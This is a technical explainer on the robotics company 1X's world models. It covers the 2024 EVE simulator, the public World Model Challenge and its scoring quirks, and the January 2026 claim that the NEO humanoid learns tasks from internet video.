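# 1X's world models before January 2026: from robot simulator to the Neo video-learning claim

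## What is a robot world model, and what did 1X announce in January 2026?

On 12 January 2026, 1X, a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, announced a new AI system for NEO, the humanoid robot it is selling for home use. An owner gives NEO a request by voice or text. The system uses the robot's current camera view to generate a short video of NEO carrying out the request, then works out from that video which movements the robot should make. 1X calls the system the 1X World Model. In robotics, a world model is a learned program that predicts what a robot will see next, given what it has seen so far and either its movements or its instructions.

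The central claim in 1X's press release (2026) came from Bernt Børnich, the company's founder and chief executive. He said that after years of developing its world model and making NEO's design "as close to human as possible", the robot "can now learn from internet-scale video" and put what it has learned to use in real surroundings. He said NEO could "transform any prompt into new actions", "even without prior examples", and that this "marks the starting point of NEO's ability to teach itself", with the aim of learning "to master nearly anything you could think to ask". Daniel Ho, an AI researcher at the company, said "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". According to the release, NEO had ironed a shirt, opened a sliding door, operated a toilet seat and brushed a person's hair without an example of any of these tasks in its dataset.

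Børnich's statement bundles together claims that are worth keeping apart. One concerns the source of the skill, which is video from the internet as well as recordings of robots. Another concerns what happens on request: a prompt becomes an action, even for a task with no earlier example. The part about NEO teaching itself is more cautious, since Børnich spoke of a starting point. The headline in The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks by watching* (2026) ran these together, and a reader could easily come away thinking that an owner plays NEO a clip of somebody ironing and NEO copies it. 1X's technical post of the same day (2026) describes a different arrangement. The web video went into the model during training, before any owner asked for anything, and at the moment of the request the system receives only a text prompt and a starting frame. (1X also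 gives success rates for eight tasks there, and concedes that pouring and drawing remain difficult.)

### The company and its robots

Børnich founded the company as Halodi Robotics in 2014, according to 1X's company history, though 1X's slides for a 2025 conference give 2015. It took the name 1X in 2023. In 1X's note on the change (2023), Børnich said that other androids have to slow down to function, while the company's own androids work at normal, "1x" speed.

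1X's first commercial humanoid was EVE, which has a human-like upper body and rolls on wheels. It is almost 1.9 metres tall and weighs 87 kilograms, according to *1X: World Modeling Challenge at CVPR2024 workshop*, a set of notes on a talk by Eric Jang, who led 1X's AI team. The company placed EVE robots in customers' factories in 2022. In March 2023 the OpenAI Startup Fund led a funding round of $23.5 million, which 1X (2023) said would pay for more EVEs and for work on a two-legged successor, NEO. 1X built its first world model from EVE's recordings.

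NEO is 1X's home robot. 1X's history dates the decision to "bet on the home" to 2023, while *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) dates the switch to only the home market to August 2024. Two prototypes followed, NEO Beta in 2024 and NEO Gamma in 2025, and the company opened orders for the product on 28 October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with the first deliveries in 2026. The version on sale weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body and hands with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving.

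NEO's body resembles a human's partly for the sake of its AI. Most internet video shows people, and 1X argues in its January post that what a person's arm does in a video carries over to NEO because NEO's arm moves in much the same way. That is why the second half of Børnich's opening clause is about making the design close to human.

When orders for NEO opened, Jang and colleagues offered owners a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who would guide the robot through a chore it did not know. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO had performed none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test autonomously. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) still expected in July 2026 that NEO would reach American homes only at the end of that year, with operators controlling it at first. Every chore that the robot cannot do alone takes up an employee's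 time and reduces the owner's privacy, so a system that really did turn any prompt into autonomous action would change the product a great deal.

### Policies, training and world models

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements based on the task and what the robot senses. If the task is to clear the table and the camera shows a plate, the policy outputs the series of joint positions that brings a hand to the plate's rim.

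Engineers usually train a policy on examples, many of which come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. For example, someone wearing a virtual-reality headset might guide NEO's arms to load a dishwasher while the robot records its camera images and the matching movements. Collecting examples this way is slow. In its January post, 1X compares its approach with vision-language-action models, a common type of policy that turns images and words directly into movements. 1X says these models need tens of thousands of hours of robot data to learn tasks that people would consider simple.

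One way to need less robot data is to split the training in two. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large, general collection: for a video model, perhaps countless clips of people opening fridges, in other people's kitchens and with no robot in sight. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a small, specific collection, such as recordings of NEO opening a fridge, so that the generated arm looks like NEO's arm and bends where NEO's arm bends. (The January system has a stage in between, on egocentric video, which is video from the viewpoint of the person doing the task.)

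Unlike a policy, a world model is a program that can predict "how the world evolves in response to an agent's behavior", as Monas and Jang (2024) define it in *1X World Model*. Here the agent is the robot. If NEO's hand pulls a curtain sideways, for example, a good world model starts from the camera image and the pull, and generates frames in which the cloth bunches up and the window comes into view. The model learns how cloth behaves from recordings, whereas the makers of a conventional simulator would have to write down the physics. *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "internal simulators".

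On the GitHub page for its 2024 contest, 1X writes *zₜ* for the compressed camera image at time *t* and *aₜ* for the robot's movement at that time. In this notation, a policy is π(*aₜ* | *zₜ*), a distribution over movements given the current image. A world model is *p*(*zₜ₊₁* | *zₜ*, *aₜ*), a distribution over the next image given the current image and movement.

### A mug on a counter

That formula includes a movement, and the January 2026 system does not fit the formula. The difference is easiest to see in a scene where a mug stands on a kitchen counter, 30 centimetres in front of NEO's right hand.

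An action-conditioned model receives a camera image and an exact list of movements, such as moving the hand forward 25 centimetres, closing the fingers and raising the arm. If a mug on the counter is 30 centimetres away, an accurate model's video shows the fingers closing five centimetres short and the arm rising without the mug. If the hand instead moves 30 centimetres, the video shows it lifting the mug. The list doesn't mention the mug or a goal of lifting it. The model only has to predict what the movements will cause, whether they are clumsy or good.

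A text-conditioned model receives the same camera image and the words "pick up the mug", but no movements. It generates a video of a hand picking up the mug, and the model determines how far the hand travels. In symbols, this is *p*(*z₁*, …, *z_T* | *z₀*, *c*), the probability of a sequence of future images given the first image *z₀* and the instruction *c*. The video may look convincing even if the distance is wrong by five centimetres, and a real hand that copied it would then miss the mug.

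A robot cannot copy a video directly, because the video consists of pixels and the robot needs joint positions. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) compares two frames and estimates the movements that lead from one to the other. Together, a text-conditioned video model and an IDM can drive a robot.

1X (2025) wrote in June 2025 that most video generators work from text, but that a world model for simulating robots has to follow exact trajectories rather than "loose directives" such as "Grab the mug". To show that its model at the time did so, the company gave it one set of opening frames and four different sequences of low-level commands. The four resulting videos showed NEO grabbing a mug, wiping the countertop, stepping backwards and playing an imaginary guitar. *1X World Model*, the accompanying report by the 1X World Model Team, also describes a recording in which the real NEO reached for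 a real mug, but the model had no information about the mug and its generated scene did not contain one. The generated gripper still followed its commands and closed on empty space. A text-conditioned model given the prompt "grab the mug" might well have generated a mug to match.

Seven months later 1X gave the same name, 1X World Model, to a text-conditioned system. People use the term for both kinds of model, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. A model can be good at predicting what given movements will do and poor at generating a feasible way to carry out an instruction, or the reverse.

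### Testing a policy, training a policy, being the policy

1X's oldest use for a world model is testing policies. The policy receives a starting image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the image that would follow, and the two repeat this until the generated attempt succeeds or fails. Each attempt, real or generated, is called a rollout. An engineer could use generated rollouts to compare two dishwasher-loading policies hundreds of times from the same starting positions, without damaging any dishes. Other groups also want to use world models for testing. *GigaWorld-1* (GigaWorld Team, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world rollouts are slow and costly and tie up both hardware and human supervisors. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lets policies act inside an action-conditioned video model and uses a second AI model, which handles both images and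 language, to score the results.

A policy that can act inside a world model can also train there, which Monas and Jang named in 2024 as a goal beyond testing. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues use a single action-conditioned model to test policies and to generate training data, on tasks that include grasping a mug. Training requires a more accurate model than testing does, because the policy adapts to the model's errors. For example, if generated mugs slide towards the hand, the policy will learn an imprecise grasp.

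The use that 1X announced in January 2026 is the third: the world model, in the company's words, is "integrated into NEO as a robot policy". The generated video serves as the plan, the IDM converts it into movements, and the robot executes them. (An action-conditioned model could steer a robot too, by predicting the results of many candidate movements so that the robot can carry out the best. That is the kind of planning Mereu and colleagues describe, and it is not how the January system works.)

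A world model used to test policies must predict failures accurately, because a model that shows every attempt succeeding is useless for testing. A model that acts as the policy never has to depict a failure, but it has to generate a success that NEO's real arm can reproduce. If a prediction is wrong during testing, an engineer can still check it on a real robot, whereas a robot that acts on the same prediction may knock the mug off the counter.

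### The published steps, June 2024 to January 2026

1X has used the name 1X World Model for three systems: a simulator in 2024, an evaluator in 2025 and a video policy in 2026. The abbreviation 1XWM refers only to the later two. 1X also ran a public contest, the 1X World Model Challenge, in which outside teams tried to predict what EVE's camera would record next.

- 18 June 2024: 1X releases the contest's first code, along with more than 100 hours of data from EVE robots.
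- 17 September 2024: Monas and Jang describe the 2024 simulator, an action-conditioned model of EVE.
- 5 November 2024: Ho and Monas (2024), in *1X World Model: Sampling Challenge Update*, announce a second contest track, on generating future video frames, and release 100 hours of raw robot video.
- 16 June 2025: 1X presents the 2025 evaluator, an action-conditioned model that also predicts whether a robot's attempt at a task will succeed.
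- October 2025: Mereu and colleagues, an outside team, publish a technical report on their contest entries.
- 12 January 2026: 1X announces the 2026 video policy, which turns text into video and video into movement on NEO.

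## Why did 1X build a learned simulator in 2024, and what could it do?

1X built the 2024 simulator to measure its robots' progress. In its September 2024 post, 1X argued that after changing the model of a robot trained on 1,000 tasks, it is very hard to know whether the robot has improved at all of them. In 1X's *AI Update*, Jang explained that when a small model (under 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) handles many tasks, new data for one task often makes the robot worse at others. A fix for picking up cups might make the robot worse at opening drawers, and engineers who retested only the cups would miss it.

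The work involved in such tests had bothered Jang since before he joined the company. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, written while he worked at Google, Jang (2021) calculated how precise they could be. The standard error of a success rate *P* measured over *N* trials is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). If a robot succeeds half the time, 5,000 trials give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 points either way. With 300 trials, the interval widens to almost six points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 55% one. Jang noted that robotics experiments rarely got near even 300 trials. To reach the higher precision on each of 1,000 tasks, testers would have to run five million trials and put the cups back in place after each one.

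In its 2025 report, 1X wrote that a full evaluation of one policy in a range of homes takes days to weeks. A single round of training can produce dozens of checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, and each needs hundreds to thousands of trials, so the company tested only the few it thought most promising. An easier method is to compare the movements a policy predicts with those of an expert, but 1X called it unreliable. A policy that reaches for a mug from the left when the expert reached from the right scores badly but may still pick it up, while one that matches the expert to within a centimetre might knock it over.

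Results also go out of date. 1X published a graph of a T-shirt-folding model whose performance declined over 50 days, and wrote that small changes in the background or lighting can make an unchanged model noticeably worse within days. If an engineer compares today's policy with a result from seven weeks ago, the difference could come from the policy or from the room, and the engineer can't rerun the old test because the room has changed.

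### Scaling laws and the Friday problem

1X also had investment in mind. It argued that scaling laws justify the huge sums behind systems like ChatGPT, and that robotics would need its own scaling laws before it could have a "ChatGPT moment". A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data, computing power or parameters. In language models it is usually a power law such as *L* = *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is the model's prediction error and *C* is the computing power spent on training. If *b* is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%, so a company can estimate the improvement before it spends the money.

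Robotics did not yet have scaling laws. On its 2025 slides, 1X compared Octo, a robot policy with 93 million parameters, to a 55-billion-parameter model, under the heading that more parameters are not always better. One explanation is that the bigger models were worse, or had too little relevant training. Jang offered another in a June 2024 talk, recorded in the notes *1X*. In his example, a team collects data on Sunday, tests a model with 100 million parameters on Monday and tests one with a billion on Friday. The bigger model does worse "because it's Friday" and the room has changed since Sunday, but the team wrongly concludes that size doesn't help. Jang also thought that scaling laws would become visible only across millions of tasks, not dozens, and nobody can run millions of tasks on real robots.

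There was soon some evidence that world models scale predictably. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) found the same types of power law in world modelling as in language modelling. Jang's view of what robotics needs has since changed. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) argued that robotics companies now train on such similar data that researchers can study scaling without real robots, by checking how well models predict recorded movements that they did not see in training. 1X had called a similar measure unreliable a year earlier. It may well be good enough for planning a budget, but someone still has to check whether the robot can complete a task such as folding a shirt.

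### Why not an ordinary simulator?

Engineers already had physics simulators for robots, such as MuJoCo and Isaac Sim. Somebody enters the shape and weight of each object, and the program calculates how the objects move when the robot pushes them. 1X acknowledged that these programs are quick and that researchers can reset them to exactly the same state before every test, which solves the Friday problem. But it objected that most of them handle rigid bodies, meaning objects that never bend, and that each object takes manual work. 1X asked how anyone would simulate a robot's hands opening a cardboard box of coffee filters or unscrewing a frozen jar of preserves.

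*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* makes the same criticism using a much simpler task, stacking blocks. To have a real robot do it, you just buy some blocks, but to simulate it you must first get the friction, masses and contacts right. In VentureBeat's *1X releases generative world models to train robots*, Jang said, as an example, that a door model from the internet is unlikely to have the same spring stiffness in its handle as the actual door, so a policy that opens the simulated door may push too gently on the real one.

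Jang had once avoided simulation altogether for similar reasons. In his 2021 essay, he estimated that matching a simulated Rubik's cube to a real one could take weeks, whereas anyone can buy a real one and put it in front of the robot. A three-year project at Google without simulators changed his mind, because testing became harder as the robot became more general. One solution he suggested then was to learn a world model from recordings and let the policy act inside it, which would combine the variety of real data with the convenience of a simulator. 1X set out to do this three years later.

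*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which came out four months before 1X's post, argues that a simulator only has to be realistic enough for policies' scores in simulation to correlate well with their scores in reality. This is a good reply to the complaint about door handles, since a handle with the wrong stiffness is harmless if the better policy still scores higher. It is a weaker reply to 1X's point about labour, because somebody still has to build the scenes, and a company whose robot will work in thousands of different kitchens needs a great many of them. The same standard applies to a learned simulator, whose scores have to track real ones however lifelike its videos look. 1X published no comparison of the two in 2024.

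### "Predict everything"

Besides testing, another reason to build a world model was to have a base for other models. Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, an essay from March of that year, argued that as large models become more expensive, a company will be able to train its biggest one only once and will have to derive everything else from it. Because nobody can foresee all the later uses, he argued, this base model should learn to generate all of its data, as a video generator does. He warned that spending the budget on a model that only predicts a robot's actions from video may produce a poor base for other tasks. He also listed learning a world model from raw images among the field's hard problems. The abstract of a talk later that month, GRASP Lab's *Data Engines for Humanoid Robots* (2024), promised an "early preview" of a general world model for humanoids.

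Jang set out the argument more fully in a talk in Seattle on 18 June 2024, the day 1X released the first code for its public contest. Microsoft's *Embodied AI Workshop at CVPR 2024* (2024), a page for a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, lists the talk as "Foundation Models for Humanoid Robots". Jang proposed flattening all of a robot's data into one long sequence and training a model to predict it, much as a language model predicts text. He borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which most data is cake and very little is frosting or cherry, and argued that scaling works better when a model trains on all of the data.

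In the contest data from that time, each camera image was a 20 by 20 grid of tokens, while the robot's movement at the same moment was a short list of joint angles, wheel speeds and gripper positions. A policy trained only to predict the movement learns from its errors on that list, but a model that also predicts the next image learns from its errors on the 400 image tokens as well, which record whether the drawer opened and where the sock landed.

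Jang left open whether a robot company should scale up policies or world models, if movements are what it ultimately cares about. He also wondered whether predicting images wastes parameters, since much of the future is random. A dropped towel can land in countless arrangements of folds, and a robot does not need to have predicted each crease to pick it up. Speed was another concern, because EVE's policy issued movements ten times a second, according to an earlier 1X post, and a large world model might not keep up. This is only an inconvenience for a simulator, since tests can run slower than real life, but it would matter much more for a world model that had to control the robot.

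### What 1X showed in September 2024

1X trained the simulator on video and movement data it had gathered over the previous year from thousands of hours of EVE robots handling objects, moving around and interacting with people. 1X wrote that the recordings came from "homes and offices", but Jang told VentureBeat that the company had collected all of the data at its own offices. Both statements could be true if 1X had furnished some of its office space like a home, but the company did not explain the discrepancy. The difference matters because the variety of real homes was a large part of the case against physics simulators.

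1X did not disclose the design or size of the simulator's network. Neither can be inferred from the baseline model that 1X published for its contest, because 1X trained that model on video alone, while the simulator in the September clips also took the robot's actions as input.

In one demonstration, 1X gave the model the same opening frames with four different series of movements. The resulting videos included EVE heading for a door on the left, heading for a door on the right, and staying in place to play air guitar. This is a basic check that the movements steer the video, because a model that ignored them would have produced four similar clips. In another demonstration, three sets of movements had EVE grasp different boxes from the same opening frames. In each video, the boxes in the gripper rose with it while the others stayed where they were. This was a harder test because the model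 had to distinguish the objects the gripper was touching from the rest of the scene and move only those objects.

1X also showed a complete T-shirt fold, which is hard for a physics simulator because cloth bends everywhere and the video has to stay consistent through many steps. Other clips showed curtains, laundry, drawers and chairs. 1X wrote that none of the action-controlled examples was in the training data. They could still resemble it closely. 1X warned contestants that its training set contained sequences similar to those in the public validation set, so a program that only looked up the nearest match would do reasonably well.

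1X disclosed the simulator's failures. Objects sometimes changed shape or colour while the robot handled them, and sometimes vanished. In one clip, a spoon correctly fell to the table when the gripper released it, but in another, a plate stayed in the air. When 1X placed EVE in front of a mirror, the generated reflection did not follow the robot's movements.

The floating plate is the most worrying of these errors for a simulator meant to test policies. Suppose one of two table-clearing policies lets go of plates too early. In reality the plates would break, but in the simulator some would float, and an automatic scorer might count them as safe. The two policies could then get equal scores. A vanishing object can instead make a good policy look like a failure. If such errors affected all policies equally, the ranking might still be correct, but a careless policy drops more plates and so benefits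 more from floating ones.

1X selected the clips, both good and bad, and gave no success rates, such as the share of generated grasps that ended as the real ones did, so it is unknown how often this happened. It described its approach as using the simulator to "evaluate our policies across millions of scenarios", but it didn't report any policy's score in the simulator alongside its score on a real EVE. The clips are decent evidence that a model trained on robot recordings can respond to exact movements and sometimes get contact, cloth and gravity right, but they don't show whether it is reliable enough to choose between two policies. 1X called predicting real performance its "holy grail" and planned to make it the last stage of its contest.

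A learned simulator also has part of the T-shirt problem. If engineers leave it unchanged, they can compare policies fairly, but the simulated room slowly stops resembling the real one. Jang acknowledged that outdated training data could cause this mismatch, and said that new recordings would fix it without anyone having to adjust a physics program by hand. After each update, the old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. This is less of a problem than it would be in a real home, because engineers can keep the old policies and rerun them all in the updated simulator.

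### From testing policies to training them

The September post ended with the larger ambition of "policy enhancement and policy training in a completely learned simulation". The notes on Jang's June talk include the same idea more tentatively, as "evaluation (+ trainng?)". VentureBeat's headline presented the release as a way to train robots, but 1X did not report training any policy in the simulator.

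To train a policy in the simulator, 1X would first have had to fix the floating plates, since a policy adapts to the errors of the simulator it trains in. The company would also have needed a way to score each attempt, so that the policy could learn which movements had worked.

When he left the company, Jang (2026) described video models in *Leaving 1X* as the "magical object" that 1X had bet on, because they generalise surprisingly well and learn from data not too different from what a robot needs to learn. This reasoning is closer to his March 2024 argument about base models than to 1X's September 2024 argument about testing. The September plan still kept the policy and the world model separate, and 1X did not propose that a robot could take its movements from the generated video.

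## What did 1X's public World Model Challenge ask for, and what did it show?

While 1X worked on its own simulator, it asked outside researchers to build one through the 1X World Model Challenge. On the contest's GitHub page, 1X wrote that a powerful enough world model would let anyone use a "neurally-simulated EVE".

1X planned three stages:

- Compression: predict the next camera image in tokenised form. 1X offered $10,000 to the first entry that got its prediction error down to 8.0 on a private test set.
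- Sampling: generate the future image itself, by any method, for another $10,000.
- Evaluation: run a set of robot policies inside a world model and rank them from best to worst. 1X left the details for later.

Only the evaluation stage would have tested the use 1X wanted a simulator for, and the company called the other two stages "intermediate goals". Starting with compression fits Jang's argument that robot models should learn by predicting tokens, as language models do. 1X repeated that argument on its slides for the CVPR conference in June 2025.

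### Predicting tokens

For most of 2024 the contest used a tokeniser called MAGVIT2, which divides a 256-by-256-pixel camera image into a 16-by-16 grid and replaces each patch with a token, one of 262,144 (2¹⁸) possible codes. Each example was a series of 16 images, half a second apart. A model received the true earlier images and had to assign probabilities to all 256 tokens of the next one.

Storing a probability for each of 262,144 codes at every position takes a great deal of memory. 1X therefore split each 18-bit code into two halves of nine bits, *x₁* and *x₂*, with 512 possible values each. The model guesses the halves separately, and its loss on a token is

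*L* = −ln *p*(*x₁*) − ln *p*(*x₂*),

averaged over all tokens. A model that guesses blindly gives each half a probability of 1/512, so its loss is 2 ln 512 = 12.48. 1X published two baseline models, with 35 million and 138 million parameters, that scored 8.99 and 8.79.

At a loss of 8.79, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 6,600, 40 times better than a blind guess. The prize threshold of 8.0 corresponds to about 1 in 3,000. The larger baseline's best guess was exactly right for only 3.2% of tokens, or about eight in each image. That is less bad than it sounds, presumably because many different tokens stand for patches that look almost the same.

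The stage is called compression because a program that can predict which tokens are likely can store them in fewer bits, just as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. Each token takes 18 bits without prediction, 12.7 bits at a loss of 8.79 and 11.5 bits at a loss of 8.0.

The baseline results suggest, though only weakly, that contestants needed a better method to reach the target loss of 8.0 and could not simply train a somewhat bigger copy of the baseline. The larger baseline has about four times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its loss is only 2% lower. A power law through those two points would reach 8.0 at roughly 43 billion parameters. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two points, and because 1X measured the baselines on its public validation set, not on the private test set.

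The rules let a model use the robot's earlier movements but not the ones that led to the next image. This made the task harder in a way that had little to do with physics. If EVE stood in front of two doors, the model had to guess which one the robot would head for. A simulator doesn't have to guess, because the policy being tested supplies the movements.

### New data, new tokeniser, new rules

1X released the first data in June 2024. It had recorded the data at its own offices and compressed it with an earlier tokeniser that had only 1,000 codes. Less than three weeks later, on 8 July, 1X switched to MAGVIT2 and warned that its first baseline, modelled on the Llama language models, would not work with the new data.

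In November 2024, 1X replaced these recordings with 100 hours of new ones, in which it had blurred people's faces. For the first time, it shared the raw video as well as the tokens, both under a non-commercial licence. With raw video, teams could choose how to compress the images or start from a video model someone else had trained. 1X described EVE's state in each frame with 25 numbers, 21 of them joint angles.

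1X also announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and used NVIDIA's new Cosmos tokeniser to prepare a compressed version of the data. MAGVIT2 compresses each image separately, while Cosmos also compresses over time. It turns 17 frames into three grids of 32 by 32 tokens, one for the first frame and one for each group of eight frames after it.

The challenge changed most in March 2025, when 1X partnered with OpenDriveLab, a research group that runs robotics and driving contests. They planned to hold it at two computer-vision conferences, CVPR in June and ICCV in October. Jack Monas of 1X announced the new terms in *Update app.py*, a revision of the contest's home page. Cosmos replaced MAGVIT2 as the standard for compression. In the sampling stage, models now had to predict an image two seconds ahead instead of half a second, and they could use the robot's future movements.

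Monas wrote that the longer interval was meant to "emphasize action controllability". Much of the picture may hardly change in half a second, so a model can do well by roughly copying the last frame. In two seconds, EVE can turn towards a different wall, and a model that doesn't account for the movements will generate the wrong one. Together, the two changes turned sampling into a test of action-conditioned models, the type 1X was building for itself.

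The frequent changes caused problems for contestants. In *1X world model challenge*, an entrant with access to a Caltech laboratory's computers describes running NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos world model on the compression data. The results were poor because NVIDIA had trained the model with a different version of the Cosmos tokeniser from the one used for 1X's dataset. The images improved when the entrant tokenised the raw video with the model's version. The entrant was also unsure whether the loss in the write-up was the one 1X would calculate.

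### Measuring the error in an image

The sampling stage used a score called PSNR, for peak signal-to-noise ratio. It compares the predicted image with the real one, pixel by pixel. If *e* is the root-mean-square error on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / *e*),

measured in decibels (dB). A higher score is better, and every six decibels halve the error. A score of 23.0 dB means a typical error of about 18 brightness levels. When 1X announced the sampling stage in November 2024, it said that a competitive entry would need around 26.5 dB, or an error of about 12 levels.

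An error of 18 levels could be a faint haze over the whole picture or a misplaced robot arm in a nearly perfect kitchen, and the PSNR would be the same.

### The winners

A team from Duke University won at CVPR. *Effective World Modeling for Humanoid Robots* (Liu, Chu and Chen) describes the team's method for the sampling stage. The team took a video model already trained on RealEstate10K, a collection of home-tour videos, and trained it further on 1X's recordings.

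By October, Revontuli, a team from two companies and universities in Finland and Scotland, led both tracks. In sampling, it scored 23.00 dB, against 21.56 for Duke and 18.51 for the third-placed entry. In compression, its loss was 6.64, against 7.50 for Duke and 7.99 for an entrant named a27sridh.

For the sampling stage, the team (Mereu and colleagues) started from Wan 2.2, an open video model with five billion parameters. Wan normally generates a video from a text prompt and one starting image. The team left the prompt empty and changed the model to continue a short video instead of a single image. They added a small network to convert EVE's joint angles and speeds into numbers that rescale and shift the model's internal signals, separately for each part of the clip, so that the generated arm would move when the real arm had. They left Wan's original weights unchanged and trained a small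 set of additional ones, a common technique called LoRA.

This took 36 hours on 32 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, while the runner-up needed about a month. Mereu and colleagues call the difference an order of magnitude, but they are comparing calendar time and do not give the other team's hardware. They also did not train the same network from scratch, so it's unclear how much of the result came from Wan's earlier training on internet video and how much from the chips.

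Even so, Revontuli's win is the contest result most relevant to the January 2026 announcement. The outside team adapted a general video model to predict a humanoid's view well enough to win, using only 100 hours of robot recordings. 1X's later claim that NEO benefits from internet video depends on the same kind of transfer. Revontuli's model had an easier task, though, because it was given the robot's movements and didn't have to generate them.

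For compression, the team trained a much simpler model from scratch in under 17 hours. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a design similar to 1X's baseline. It alternated between comparing tokens within a single grid and comparing tokens at the same position over time. This took roughly a fifth as many comparisons as a standard transformer, which compares every token with every other token across all the frames. To generate the future, the model picked the most probable token at each position, because choosing at random according to the probabilities usually gave a higher loss.

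### Winning by blurring

Video models like Wan start from random noise, so they give a slightly different prediction each time. Revontuli generated 20 predictions for each clip and submitted their average. On the test set, a single prediction scored 21.05 dB, the average of five scored 22.11 and the average of 20 scored 22.42. (The winning 23.00 came from a version that had also trained on the validation data.)

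The averaged images looked worse. Mereu and colleagues measured them on the validation set with LPIPS and FID. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, and FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better for both. Going from one prediction to 20 raised LPIPS from 0.137 to 0.201 and FID from 40 to 91. SSIM, which measures structural similarity, improved along with PSNR. The blur appeared mainly where there was a lot of motion, such as around EVE's arms.

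PSNR rewards this because it is based on mean squared error, which penalises large errors heavily. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to show a dark arm, at brightness 50, or a pale wall, at 200. A model that picks one of them is exactly right half the time and wrong by 150 levels the other half, which gives a mean squared error of 11,250. A model that always predicts 125, a grey that will never occur, is wrong by 75 levels every time, but its mean squared error is half as large, at 5,625.

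The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much averaging should help a good model. If a model's predictions vary exactly as much as reality does, with variance σ², a single prediction has an expected squared error of 2σ², and the average of *N* predictions has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/*N*)σ². Averaging 20 predictions would therefore gain 2.8 dB. Revontuli gained 2.25 dB on the validation set and 1.37 dB on the test set.

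Duke had also blurred its images with a standard filter and corrected their range of brightness, which together added 1.2 dB, according to Mereu and colleagues. Revontuli's single prediction, at 21.05 dB, would have lost to Duke's 21.56. If neither team had processed its images, Revontuli would probably still have won, by about 21.0 to 20.4. But both winning scores partly reflect blurring, which has nothing to do with how well the models represented EVE's surroundings.

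### Scores that can't be compared

Revontuli's loss of 6.64 can't be compared directly with 1X's baseline of 8.79 or the prize line of 8.0, because it measures something different. The Cosmos tokens use a different set of codes and cover several frames at once, contestants in 2025 could use future movements, and the new loss counts only the 500 tokens with the highest predicted probability at each position. Even the third-placed entry, at 7.99, was below 8.0 on this scale.

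The PSNR scores are also hard to compare. The best team scored 3.5 dB below 1X's 26.5 dB target, but 1X announced that target when the task was to predict half a second ahead.

Other researchers used the recordings outside the contest, with conditions of their own. Ali, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid World Models*, trained small models on the 100 hours of EVE video, using one or two graphics cards. They wanted something that a university laboratory could afford, having found that NVIDIA's Cosmos model took over an hour to generate 121 frames on their equipment. Their best type of model, with 200 to 320 million parameters, reached about 29 dB. (Sridhar's university email address begins with a27sridh, so the third-placed compression entry probably came from the same group.)

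A score of 29 dB would have won the sampling stage easily, but these models predicted only the next eight frames, or about a quarter of a second. Ali and colleagues also passed the real frames through the tokeniser before comparing them with the predictions, so any detail the tokeniser lost did not count as an error. Even so, the robot's fingers often came out blurry and tangled.

*SAMPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the 1X data as one of several tests for a new model design. Its model predicted ten frames from two and scored 25.7 dB, against 24.1 dB for an earlier model, iVideoGPT. Both models had the same task, so it is fair to compare them with each other, but not with Revontuli.

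| Result | What the model had to predict | Could it use the future movements? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X's larger baseline, 2024 | Image 0.5 seconds ahead, in MAGVIT2 tokens | No | Loss 8.79 |
| Revontuli, compression | Next 17 frames (0.6 seconds), in Cosmos tokens | Yes | Loss 6.64 |
| 1X's sampling target, November 2024 | Image 0.5 seconds ahead | No | 26.5 dB |
| Revontuli, sampling | Image 2 seconds ahead | Yes | 23.00 dB |
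| Humanoid World Models | Next 8 frames (0.3 seconds) | Yes | About 29 dB |
| SAMPO | Next 10 frames | Yes | 25.7 dB |

### Would a better score help a robot?

A model that scores well two seconds ahead must at least follow the robot's large movements, because turning the camera the wrong way makes the whole picture wrong. For handling objects, however, the important part of the picture is usually small. The sampling images were 512 by 512 pixels, so a mug 40 pixels across takes up about 0.6% of one. If the mug vanishes from a prediction, and the counter behind it differs from the mug by 50 brightness levels, a score of 23.0 dB drops to 22.8. That drop is much smaller than the 1.4 dB Revontuli gained by averaging 20 predictions.

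Averaged predictions would be a poor way to test a policy. The policy would receive a picture with smeared or half-transparent arms, unlike anything in its training, and nobody could tell whether the hand was holding the mug. An engineer would do better to keep the 20 predictions separate and count how many end with the mug in the hand. Mereu and colleagues write that the best way to use such a model for decisions "remains an open question".

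In September 2024, 1X said the sampling stage would focus on how well and how quickly a model could generate video. But the 2025 contest didn't limit computing time, so entrants could generate 20 predictions for every answer without penalty. A robot that waited for all 20 before each decision would be slower to act.

*SAMPO* provides some direct evidence on how image scores relate to control. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their model on image quality, using a dataset of a robot arm pushing objects, and on planning, using simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. In planning, a program tries out movements inside the model. The version with the lowest PSNR, 23.1 dB, had the highest planning success, at 72.2 on a scale where planning with the true simulator scores 100, while the version with the highest PSNR, 26.7 dB, had the lowest planning success, at 70.6.

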